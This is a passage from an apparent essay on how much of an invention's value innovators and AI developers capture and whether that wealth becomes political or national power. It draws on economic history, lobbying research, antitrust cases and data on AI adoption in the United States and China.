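Erosion is the reason the second figure is so much smaller than the first. Take an invention that initially saves society $100 million a year, in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year:

| Years since the invention | Saving that year | Innovator's share | Innovator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 7% | $7 million |
| 5 | $116 million | 2.6% | $3 million |
| 10 | $135 million | 0.9% | $1.3 million |
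| 20 | $182 million | 0.1% | $0.2 million |

Nordhaus discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The saving grows by 3 percent a year, so its present value falls by 7 percent a year. The present value of the innovator's part falls by 27 percent a year, because the innovator's share of the saving also shrinks by 20 percent a year. A stream that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate x adds up to 1/x, so an innovator who starts with 7 percent of the saving gets 0.07 × 0.07/0.27, or about 1.8 percent, of the total. Nordhaus reports 2.2 percent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3. He may have used the average of his eight estimates of the first-year share, 8.3 percent, which would give 2.2.

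The exact number is not very reliable. Nordhaus could not estimate the erosion rate and the first-year share together, so he assumed one of them. With erosion rates from 10 to 40 percent, his estimates of the first-year share range from under 2 percent to about 21 percent. Extra profits, however, stay near half a percent of output in most versions. When he tried to model how margins change from year to year, he got absurd results, such as negative erosion. He blamed the business cycle, since profits and productivity both rise in a boom. This pattern could distort his main estimates too.

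Two other limits of the estimate matter more for political power. First, it leaves out normal returns, yet a company that earns an ordinary 10 percent on a $50 billion laboratory has $5 billion a year to spend, some of which it can spend on politics. Second, the 2.2 percent is an average share. A small share of an enormous benefit can still be a fortune, and the average could be 2.2 percent even if thousands of inventors kept nothing and a few kept a great deal.

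Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the internet bubble of the late 1990s. If the new technology firms could have kept 90 percent of the value they created, their market value should have risen by $5.8 trillion, which is close to the actual rise. If they kept 7 percent, it should have risen by about $410 billion. A year later, in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on investors' failure to see how little of that value firms would keep. He was right about most of the firms, but a few survivors, such as Amazon, later became worth more than a trillion dollars each.

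### Complementary assets

In a 1986 article, which he revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece argues that how much an innovator gains from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it.

Few inventions are hard to copy. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can design their way around many other patents at modest cost. A firm can keep a recipe secret, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup, but it can't hide the design of a product that customers can take apart. Teece cites the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems, as something almost impossible to protect. AI's most impressive results so far have also been in mathematics, where anyone who reads a proof can use it for free.

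If rivals can copy an invention, the profit goes to whoever has the factories, repair staff and sales network. Some of these assets are easy to find; a company with a new running shoe, for example, can hire one of many factories. But if only a few firms have what the inventor needs, they can demand most of the profit, or copy the product and sell it themselves.

The British company EMI, best known for its records, learned this with the CT scanner. In the late 1960s one of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, produced an image of a pig's brain. The scanner that followed showed cross-sections of the human body, and Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973.

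Hospitals had never owned anything as complicated as EMI's scanner. They needed training and quick repairs, and EMI had no organisation to provide them. General Electric and a smaller American firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations with hospitals. They took EMI's scanner apart, improved on it and entered the market. In 1977 the American government began to require approval for expensive equipment, which shrank the market just as competition was growing. Technicare overtook EMI in 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. The same year, EMI's losses forced it to accept a takeover by another British company, and General Electric later acquired the scanner business.

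EMI's lead was real, and courts later upheld some of its patents, so it still received royalties. Teece thinks it could have kept much more by partnering with a company like Siemens. That is easy to say afterwards, and Siemens would have wanted a large share too.

IBM's 1981 personal computer was technically ordinary, but the company had a trusted name and a large sales force, and the machine became the industry standard. Teece thought IBM might have permanently eclipsed Apple. Instead, other companies cloned the computer, and most of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the two parts that every clone needed. IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005.

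Richard Trevithick lacked almost every complementary asset. He patented his high-pressure steam engine in 1802, and two years later his locomotive pulled ten tons of iron along a tramway in Wales. But its weight broke many of the brittle cast-iron rails. Railways became profitable only after ironmakers learned to roll stronger rails, and by then other engineers were building the locomotives. Trevithick spent a decade in South America, came home with nothing and asked Parliament for a reward, which it refused. When he died in 1833, his fellow workers paid for the funeral.

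Employees who invent things usually gain even less than their firms do. In 2018 Philippe Aghion and colleagues used Finnish records to study how incomes changed inside firms after a patent application. The inventors received only 8 percent of the private gains, while the firms' owners received over 44 percent and other workers shared the rest. An AI model has a weaker claim than any of these people because it cannot legally own anything, so the gains from its inventions go to its developer or its users.

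### Drugs, platforms and secrets

Drug companies are the usual exception to Nordhaus's average. A patent on a molecule is hard to design around, and Nordhaus notes that drug makers seem to keep much of the value of a new product while the patent lasts. But high profits don't always mean a large share of the benefit. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in 2006 that the makers of HIV drugs kept only about 5 percent of it, because the extra years of life were worth far more to patients than the price of the drugs.

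Platforms with network effects, which become more useful as more people use them, are a stronger exception. Developers wrote programs for Microsoft's Windows because most people had it, and people bought Windows because most programs ran on it. A competitor with a slightly better operating system had neither the programs nor the users. In Nordhaus's model, network effects reduce d, so the lead can last long after others have copied the technology. Even then, firms pay to protect their lead. Google spent $26 billion in 2021 on making its search engine the default in browsers and on phones.

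A third way to keep the gains is to use an invention without selling it. The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, which trades with secret statistical models. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, its main fund earned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But the firm had to limit the fund's size because very large trades would have moved prices against it. An AI company could also keep its best model for its own use. It would then keep more of the benefit, but from a smaller market.

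There is also some evidence that firms now keep more of the gains from their inventions than they did in Nordhaus's period. In 2020 Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that American firms' average markup (the gap between the price and the cost of making one more unit, as a percentage of that cost) rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Most of the increase came from a minority of firms with very high markups. When James Traina counted marketing and management among the costs, he found a much smaller rise. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a software firm also needs a high markup to cover its research. The same researchers who estimated the 61 percent markup found that average profit rates rose from about 1 to 8 percent. It is unclear how much of the extra profit came from innovation and how much from weaker competition, for example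 after mergers.

### What money buys in politics

In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four in five affluent people favoured, and 18 percent of those that only one in five favoured. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect.

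This is weaker evidence that wealth brings political control than it seems, because the affluent people in the study were around the 90th percentile of income, a group that includes many dentists and few owners of technology companies. They also agreed with average earners most of the time. In 2017 another group of political scientists found that when majorities of the two groups disagreed, which happened on 185 proposals, the richer group got its way 53 percent of the time.

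Studies of lobbying also give mixed results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years, and reported in 2009 that the side with more money was barely more likely to win. More than half of the issues ended with no change in policy. Both sides often included rich organisations. These results may understate the power of money, because existing laws favour groups that won earlier fights, and those groups only need to prevent change.

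Lobbying can be very profitable. A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Raquel Alexander and colleagues calculated that firms that had lobbied for it saved $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying. The researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded, so this return is far above average.

A 2016 study by the economist Karam Kang helps to reconcile these findings by showing how a firm can profit from politics without controlling it. Kang examined energy policy in one two-year Congress and estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, yet earned an average return of more than 130 percent. For example, a firm that spent $1 million to raise the chance of a $500 million subsidy by half a percentage point would gain $2.5 million on average, even though its lobbying would make no difference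 199 times out of 200.

Donors who got rich from the same technology may want different things. In the 2016 election, Simons was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, while Robert Mercer, who helped run Renaissance, was one of the largest to the Republicans. Each gave more than $20 million.

### Governments against leading firms

The most direct test of whether wealth brings political control is what happens when a government decides to restrain a rich, technically advanced firm.

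John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it refined some 90 percent of American oil. Its chemists found a way to remove the sulphur from Ohio crude, but pipelines and secret discounts from railways probably gave it a bigger advantage. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Competitors had already cut its market share to around two-thirds. Rockefeller lost control of the industry, but he kept his shares in the new companies and became richer than before as their prices rose.

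For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all American long-distance telephone lines and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. When the government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker in 1949, the Defense Department, which relied on the company for weapons research, lobbied on AT&T's behalf. Under a mild settlement in 1956, AT&T kept the equipment maker but had to license its existing patents, most of them for free, and stay out of the computer business. The government sued again in 1974. The Defense Department again asked for leniency, but the Justice Department refused, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. Customers' dependence on the network did not protect the firm's owners, because the same engineers could run it under different management.

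**Ant Group**, a Chinese company, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. On October 24, 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest stock market launch up to then. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start. Ant then had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of the company.

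The American government needed years in court to do what the Chinese government did in ten days, but all three firms lost. None of them had soldiers or police, and none tried to defy the final order. Their wealth paid for lawyers, delay and better terms. These cases are famous partly because the state won, so they are not evidence of how often states win.

In 2020, Uber and other app companies won an exemption from a California law that took effect that year and would have made many of their drivers employees, with a right to a minimum wage and sick pay. The companies put the exemption, Proposition 22, on the November ballot and spent about $200 million promoting it. Roughly 59 percent of voters supported it, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2024. The companies needed the voters' authority to overrule the legislature. Their win did not give them control of labour policy, and in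 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions.

### How much AI developers keep

AI is an extreme case for theories of who gains from invention, because its developers may be creating a great deal of value while competing fiercely on price. The clearest evidence about consumers comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment, set at random for each person between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted $124.50, but the median was about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts account for most of the value. Multiplying the average by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a higher figure for July, $183 billion, because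 the number of users had grown, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the March figure with a forecast that developers would take in $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. On those numbers, developers received less than 8 percent of the combined total, before paying their costs. But the survey respondents did not actually give anything up, and what people say they would accept is often unreliable. The comparison also leaves out business customers, who pay much more. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

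That revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed the high cost of renting computers at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts also cost the company about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Excluding the donations and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent.

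Anthropic's lead in any one model erodes very quickly. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. By comparison, an innovator's share takes about three and a half years to halve at Nordhaus's erosion rate. The comparison is imperfect because many customers were presumably moving from one Anthropic model to the next, so the company kept their business. But it must continue to pay for new models to keep these customers.

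The accounts also show Teece's complementary assets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent out computing power, ran the online marketplaces that brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. OpenAI depended even more on one supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites reports that OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company.

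Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pushes prices down further. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI help with coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek, a Chinese one.

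Open models consistently handled less than 30 percent of the text that customers processed, according to an earlier version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which the blogger whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Closed models would have lost most of their business if customers cared only about price and test scores. *State of AI* (2026), which uses data from the same online marketplace, finds that models priced 10 percent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, and that closed models tend to do the most valuable work. More expensive models are usually better, though, so the small difference in use does not show that a developer could raise its prices without losing customers. Closed models may also benefit from something like a network effect. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which firms that build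 products on one developer's AI learn to adapt it cheaply, which gives them a reason not to switch.

Investors expect Anthropic to do very well. When its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors may be making the mistake Nordhaus saw in the 1990s, but the price could also be reasonable. If Anthropic kept only 2.2 percent of the value it created, its models would have to produce benefits worth about $90 trillion over all future years to justify the price. That is somewhat less than the world economy produces in one year. People who think AI will transform the economy could therefore expect its developers to become the richest firms in history, even if almost all of the benefit goes to everyone else.

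## Why some states turn invention into power and others do not

Nordhaus's estimates suggest that almost all of an invention's value goes to people other than the inventor, but those people may live in another country. For example, the English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German firms were making more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Political scientists have two main theories about which states gain power from new technology.

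According to leading-sector theory, a state rises when its firms dominate the most important new industries of the time, such as cotton, then steel and chemicals, then electronics. High profits in those industries make the whole country richer than its rivals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

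Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that leadership goes to the state best at diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology after its first use. The technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries once most firms have adopted them. Suppose a new industry makes up 5 percent of an economy and doubles its productivity, while a general-purpose technology raises productivity by 10 percent in the other 95 percent. The new industry adds 5 percent to the whole economy's productivity, and the general-purpose technology adds 9.5 percent.

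Ding thinks diffusion depends mainly on how many people have ordinary engineering skills, and less on elite scientists. For example, a factory owner who wants to replace a steam engine with electric motors needs someone nearby who can redesign the factory.

The two theories predict different things:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the rising state does best | Invents first and keeps rivals out | Adopts widely |
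| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | Top scientists and specialists | Large numbers of average engineers |

Ding checked these predictions against the history of three industrial revolutions. He also compared a larger set of countries statistically and found that countries training more software engineers tended to adopt computers more widely.

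### Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain led the world both in cotton and in the general use of machinery, so its rise fits either theory. Evidence of where productivity grew could help distinguish them. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, notes that cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income. Ding credits the slow spread of iron machines and factories through the rest of the economy. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he plays down inventors like James Watt and argues that British mechanics and machinists were on average more skilled than those of France or the Netherlands. Many of the British workers learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

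Economic historians disagree about how broad the growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity rose quickly in only a few industries, including textiles and iron. In 1997 Peter Temin objected that Britain also exported many other manufactured goods, which suggests that it had become good at making those too. Crafts and Harley answered that Britain needed exports to pay for food for its growing population, so it could have exported these goods without greatly improving how it made them. If they are right, the British case supports Ding less than he thinks. In a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding says that his book tries to explain only how technology could have made Britain the most productive economy, not its whole rise.

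Germany and the United States both challenged Britain between about 1870 and 1914. Germany had the dye industry and the best research laboratories, so under leading-sector theory it should have been the stronger challenger. But the United States overtook Britain in output per person soon after 1900. Ding attributes this to the American system of manufactures, in which machine tools cut parts so precisely that any part fitted any copy of the product. The method spread from guns to sewing machines and bicycles. Colleges that states founded with federal land grants trained mechanical engineers across the country.

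Electricity came too late to explain the American lead. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors provided about 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and did not provide more than half until around 1920.

Germany's failure to take the lead is good evidence against leading-sector theory, but the evidence for Ding's own explanation is weaker. In 1998 the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared productivity industry by industry and found that American factories were already far more productive than British ones in 1870. The United States later overtook Britain mostly because its workers left farming and its services became more productive. Machine tools may have helped with both, but they cannot be the direct cause of most of the change.

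In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and polls found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. According to ChinaTalk, Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan was slow to use computers outside the electronics industry because its centralised universities trained too few software engineers. American universities had more freedom to create computer science departments, and they attracted students from abroad.

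Japan is the clearest test of the two theories because it had the leading sectors and still did not overtake the United States. But Japan's stock and property markets also crashed in 1990, its banks were in trouble for years afterwards, and Ding accepts that economic policy contributed to the outcome. A 2023 study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that Japan's output per working-age adult grew slightly faster than America's between 1998 and 2019. Much of the stagnation after the 1990s was therefore due to an ageing population.

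In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, David Kang argues that Japan never had a chance because it had too few people. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of America's and its total output at 71 percent. But Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so if its output per person was 85 percent of the American level, its total output was only a little over 40 percent. The two figures therefore cannot use the same exchange rate, and the 71 percent probably reflects the very high value of the yen in 1995. This makes Kang's objection stronger than Ding allows, and Japan's case weaker evidence about the role of computers than it seems.

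Drezner mainly objects that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. The choice of technology matters because machine tools fit the timing of America's rise but electricity, the textbook example, does not, and a researcher who is free to choose will usually find one that fits. Ding replies that others have found ways to spot such technologies early. For example, Sergio Petralia counts how many classes of patents use a given technology's vocabulary.

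### Steel in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists and engineers, and it often led the world in inventing things that its own factories hardly used, such as continuous steel casting. In the older method, workers poured liquid steel into moulds, let it harden into ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. A continuous caster feeds the steel through a water-cooled mould and draws it out as one long solid strand, which saves fuel and wastes less metal. Soviet engineers were using the process in industry by the 1950s, and the country later licensed it to foreign firms. But in 1980 the Soviet Union made only 10.7 percent of its steel this way, compared with 59 percent in Japan.

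Soviet managers had little reason to adopt continuous casting, because planners judged them largely by how many tons they produced. Suppose that 100 tons of liquid steel yield 80 tons of slabs by the old method and 95 tons by continuous casting. A steelworks that has to deliver 80 tons of slabs then needs only 84 tons of liquid steel. A private owner would welcome the savings in iron and fuel, but a manager with a target of 100 tons of liquid steel would miss it by 16 percent. Installing the caster would also stop production for a while, putting that year's bonus at risk. Technical ignorance at the top was not the problem, since Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, had trained as a metallurgical engineer.

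The United States made only about 20 percent of its steel by continuous casting in 1980, so markets do not guarantee quick adoption either. A 1977 study by Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and R. W. Davies, which compared Soviet and Western technology in a range of industries, is better evidence that the Soviet Union had a general problem. In most of those industries, the Soviet Union had not narrowed the gap over the previous 15 to 20 years. A 1969 CIA report that Ding cites in ChinaTalk similarly concluded that new ideas did not spread by themselves from one Soviet factory to another.

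Ding links this failure to stagnant productivity and eventually to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The link to productivity is plausible, but historians also blame the collapse on falling oil prices, nationalism and Gorbachev's reforms. The Soviet Union was a superpower for four decades despite its backward factories. It controlled Eastern Europe, and by the late 1970s it had at least as many nuclear warheads as the United States. A country with half of America's output can match American military spending if it spends more than twice as large a share of its output on the military. The Soviet government did roughly this, so poor diffusion strained the Soviet economy long before it made Soviet power unsustainable.

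### Early arrival and heavy use

Other countries besides the Soviet Union have also had technologies without using them widely. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over the last two centuries. For each technology in each country, it plots a curve showing how use grew relative to the size of the economy. If one country's curve for telephones has the same shape as another's but starts 20 years later, the country's adoption lag is 20 years longer. If the curve is also half as high, the country's intensity of use is half as great.

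On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after it was invented. Spinning spindles took 130 years and the internet took 6. Poor countries used to get new technologies much later than rich ones, but most of this difference has disappeared. The gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use technologies has grown. The average country used spindles about 83 percent as intensively as Western countries did, but it used the internet only 47 percent as intensively and cars 27 percent.

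In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. Comin and Mestieri estimated when technologies arrived in each country and how intensively they were used, then put these estimates into a model of economic growth. The model reproduced about three-quarters of the widening. Late arrival of technologies explains about half of the growth in the gap before 1900, and differences in intensity of use account for the divergence after that. When they kept intensity at its pre-industrial level in the model, the income gap in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

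These results support Ding's emphasis on diffusion, but Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. They also do not try to explain why poor countries use technology less, so the study does not show that a lack of engineers is the reason.

A count of machines also doesn't show whether anyone maintains them. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow retells a Russian story about craftsmen who fit horseshoes to a tiny mechanical flea from England, a brilliant feat that leaves the flea unable to dance. One of the craftsmen then learns in England that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but he dies before he can warn the tsar.

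### State capacity and the cost of war

A tsar who never hears about the muskets has a problem of state capacity, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways. Economists often use taxes as a share of national income, because to collect taxes a government has to find out what people earn and make them pay. But the tax share also depends on what voters want. The United States collects a smaller share than Denmark, and few people would conclude that its state is weaker. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman combined 21 indicators of how well governments raised money, kept order and ran their administrations from 1960 to 2015. In a 2014 study, Alberto Chong and colleagues posted ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries. Every country had agreed to return such letters, but the number that came back ranged from none to all ten.

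Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth linked state capacity to military technology in a 2015 article on early modern Europe. Cannons, fortresses that could withstand them and large standing armies made war much more expensive after 1500. Whether a ruler responds by building up his tax system depends on whether money decides wars. For example, a ruler might be able to spend 10 on tax offices that will bring in 20 if he survives. If he has an even chance of being conquered whatever he does, he can expect only 10 back, so he gains nothing by building them. If the extra money raises his chance of survival to 80 percent, he can expect 16, so he builds them.

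Gennaioli and Voth argue that rulers of united countries responded to expensive war by building stronger states. Where nobles or provinces could block new taxes, rulers fell behind. In data on 374 battles, the side with more tax revenue was more likely to win, and its advantage grew over time. By the late eighteenth century, Britain collected more than ten times as much silver per person as Poland, where a single member of parliament could veto any law. Polish officers knew how to use cannons, but their king could not pay for enough. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

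Expensive weapons seem to have helped the states that could already organise themselves and widened their lead over the others. But the battle data do not show that tax revenue alone won wars. A government that collects taxes well probably also supplies its troops well, and winning wars itself raises revenue by adding taxpayers.

Economic leadership brought the United States little influence while its government was weak. By 1890 it had the largest economy in the world but an army smaller than Bulgaria's. The political writer Fareed Zakaria argues in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that presidents and secretaries of state had wanted to expand abroad for decades, but the federal government was too weak to turn the nation's wealth into ships and soldiers until the 1890s.

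A capable state can also waste a lead in weapons. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War. In 1918 it put naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which gave priority to bombers, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. By then the American and Japanese navies had better carrier aircraft. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that when an innovation requires armed forces to reorganise, the inventor often loses its lead to a country with fewer established practices to abandon.

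### Song China

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) was probably the most inventive society in the world. Its people used the compass at sea, printed with movable type and paid with paper money, and its armies had bombs and early flamethrowers. Yet it lost its northern half, including the capital, to the Jurchens of Manchuria in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279.

The Song put its inventions to use, and printed books, iron tools and better rice spread widely. The state was also capable by the standards of the time. It collected a great deal of tax, held examinations to choose its officials and in the 1040s kept more than a million soldiers. The Song did well, at least economically, as one would expect from Ding's criteria.

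The Song dynasty's problems were mostly military and political. It never controlled the northern grasslands where its enemies bred horses, so it was short of cavalry. Its founder was a general who had seized the throne, and he and his successors limited their generals' power so that none could do the same. From 1005 the court paid its northern neighbour silver and silk every year in return for peace, which was cheaper than fighting. It later made the mistake of helping the Jurchens destroy this neighbour, which left it bordering a stronger enemy. A century later it helped the Mongols destroy the Jurchens, with the same result.

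Song technology also spread to the dynasty's enemies. The Jurchens captured craftsmen and soon had gunpowder bombs. The Mongols used Chinese engineers, sailors and defecting commanders. To take Xiangyang, the fortress that blocked their way south, they brought in specialists from the Middle East who built bigger catapults than the Song had. Invention and wide adoption together did not save the dynasty, though its technology probably helped delay the end, since the Mongols needed more than 40 years to conquer southern China, longer than they took almost anywhere else.

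### Does early technology predict later wealth?

Over very long periods, technology looks more decisive than the Song case suggests. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the territories of more than 100 modern countries from 0 to 1 on the technologies people there used in 1000 BC, 0 AD and 1500. The scores for 1500 covered 24 technologies, including firearms, paper, steel and ploughs. China scored 0.88 and Western Europe 0.94, while the Americas averaged 0.14.

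The score for 1500 explains 18 percent of the variation between countries in the logarithm of income per person in 2002. Using the logarithm keeps a few very rich countries from dominating the result. A country with a score of 1 in 1500 was on average about five times as rich in 2002 as one with a score of 0. The two older scores predict technology in 1500 but do not reliably predict modern income.

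The United States, Canada and Australia are exceptions to the pattern, because people there had few of these technologies in 1500 and the countries are now among the richest. When Comin and colleagues scored each country by where the ancestors of its present population lived in 1500, the share of variation explained rose from 18 to 50 percent. Technical knowledge and its advantages moved with people. In North America, the wealth now belongs mostly to the descendants of those who displaced the earlier inhabitants.

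This is the best evidence that an early technical lead lasts, but it hardly counts against Ding, because the scores record which technologies a society used, not which it invented. Europe therefore gets full credit for paper and gunpowder, which were Chinese inventions. The scores also record only whether anyone in the most advanced culture within each country's present borders used a technology. Something else that lasted, such as good government, might explain the link. Comin and colleagues tested this by removing each country's average level of technology and comparing its industries with one another. Places that had been ahead in a particular field, such as transport, still tended to stay ahead in it, which generally good government would not explain.

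Other researchers doubt that early leads last so long. *Another, Simpler Look* ranks eight to eleven world regions at sixteen points over up to ten thousand years, and finds that the order stays fairly stable for a while and then changes. China fell far behind after 1500. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead* reports that Comin and colleagues do not think their results predict the future, because technology now spreads much faster.

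### AI adoption in China and the United States

Ding applies his theory to AI and expects the United States to gain more from it than China. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that people who assess China's rise give too much weight to its large output of scientific papers and patents. In his book he points to China's shortage of well-trained software engineers and its companies' slow adoption of earlier digital technology. He therefore thinks that American politicians worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would do more harm.

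Estimates of how many people use AI in the United States and China differ widely. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans and about 16 percent of working-age Chinese had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. But Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, which are much less common in China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 43 percent of the whole population, up from 249 million a year earlier. An August 2025 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. Since the Chinese percentage includes children and the very old, the two countries might be about equal.

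Ding's theory is mainly about firms, and the evidence on them is thinner. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than a fifth of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025, so by this measure the United States was still at an early stage. Chinese factories are clearly not slow to adopt new equipment in general. According to the International Federation of Robotics, they installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed 34,200. China's government has also made diffusion a goal. In August 2025 it published a plan for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027.

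These figures make it hard to believe that China generally fails to spread technology. A narrower version of Ding's view may still be right, because American companies have long spent more on software and cloud computing, which makes it easier for them to add AI. How much this matters for national power depends partly on how one measures power. In the roundtable, Ding favours a measure that combines total output with output per person, and puts China's total output at about 65 percent of America's. Because China has four times as many people, its output per person is only 16 percent of America's. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, however, China's total output is already larger than America's.

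Ding, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to take decades to change the economy, because earlier general-purpose technologies took that long. Two of his critics in the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers. Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because training enough electrical engineers took a generation. If AI systems can adapt AI to a hospital or a tractor factory, a country with few software engineers could catch up quickly, and a shortage of computer chips might hold it back more than a shortage of skill.

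## Scientists and engineers in politics

Ding argues that a country with many engineers may become more powerful, but its engineers may still have little say in how it is run. In recent US Congresses, about ten of the 535 members have been engineers, while about a third have had law degrees. Engineers make up about 1 percent of American workers, so they hold at least their share of seats. But they hold far fewer than lawyers, who are no more numerous in the workforce.

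These figures do not show whether engineers lack political ability or prefer other work. Better evidence comes from countries that tested almost all their young men and later recorded which of them reached top positions.

### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

Sweden had compulsory military service for decades, and the armed forces tested nearly every man at about 18. A written test of cognitive ability covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored him on qualities such as initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Both scores run from 1 to 9 with an average of about 5, and two points equal one standard deviation. A man one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of other men.

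In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of who ran companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives, and 148 of these had run companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor ($1.3 billion). The average scores were:

| Group | Cognitive test | Technical part of the test | Interview |
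|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Engineers | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Physicians | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Lawyers | 6.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Heads of small companies | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
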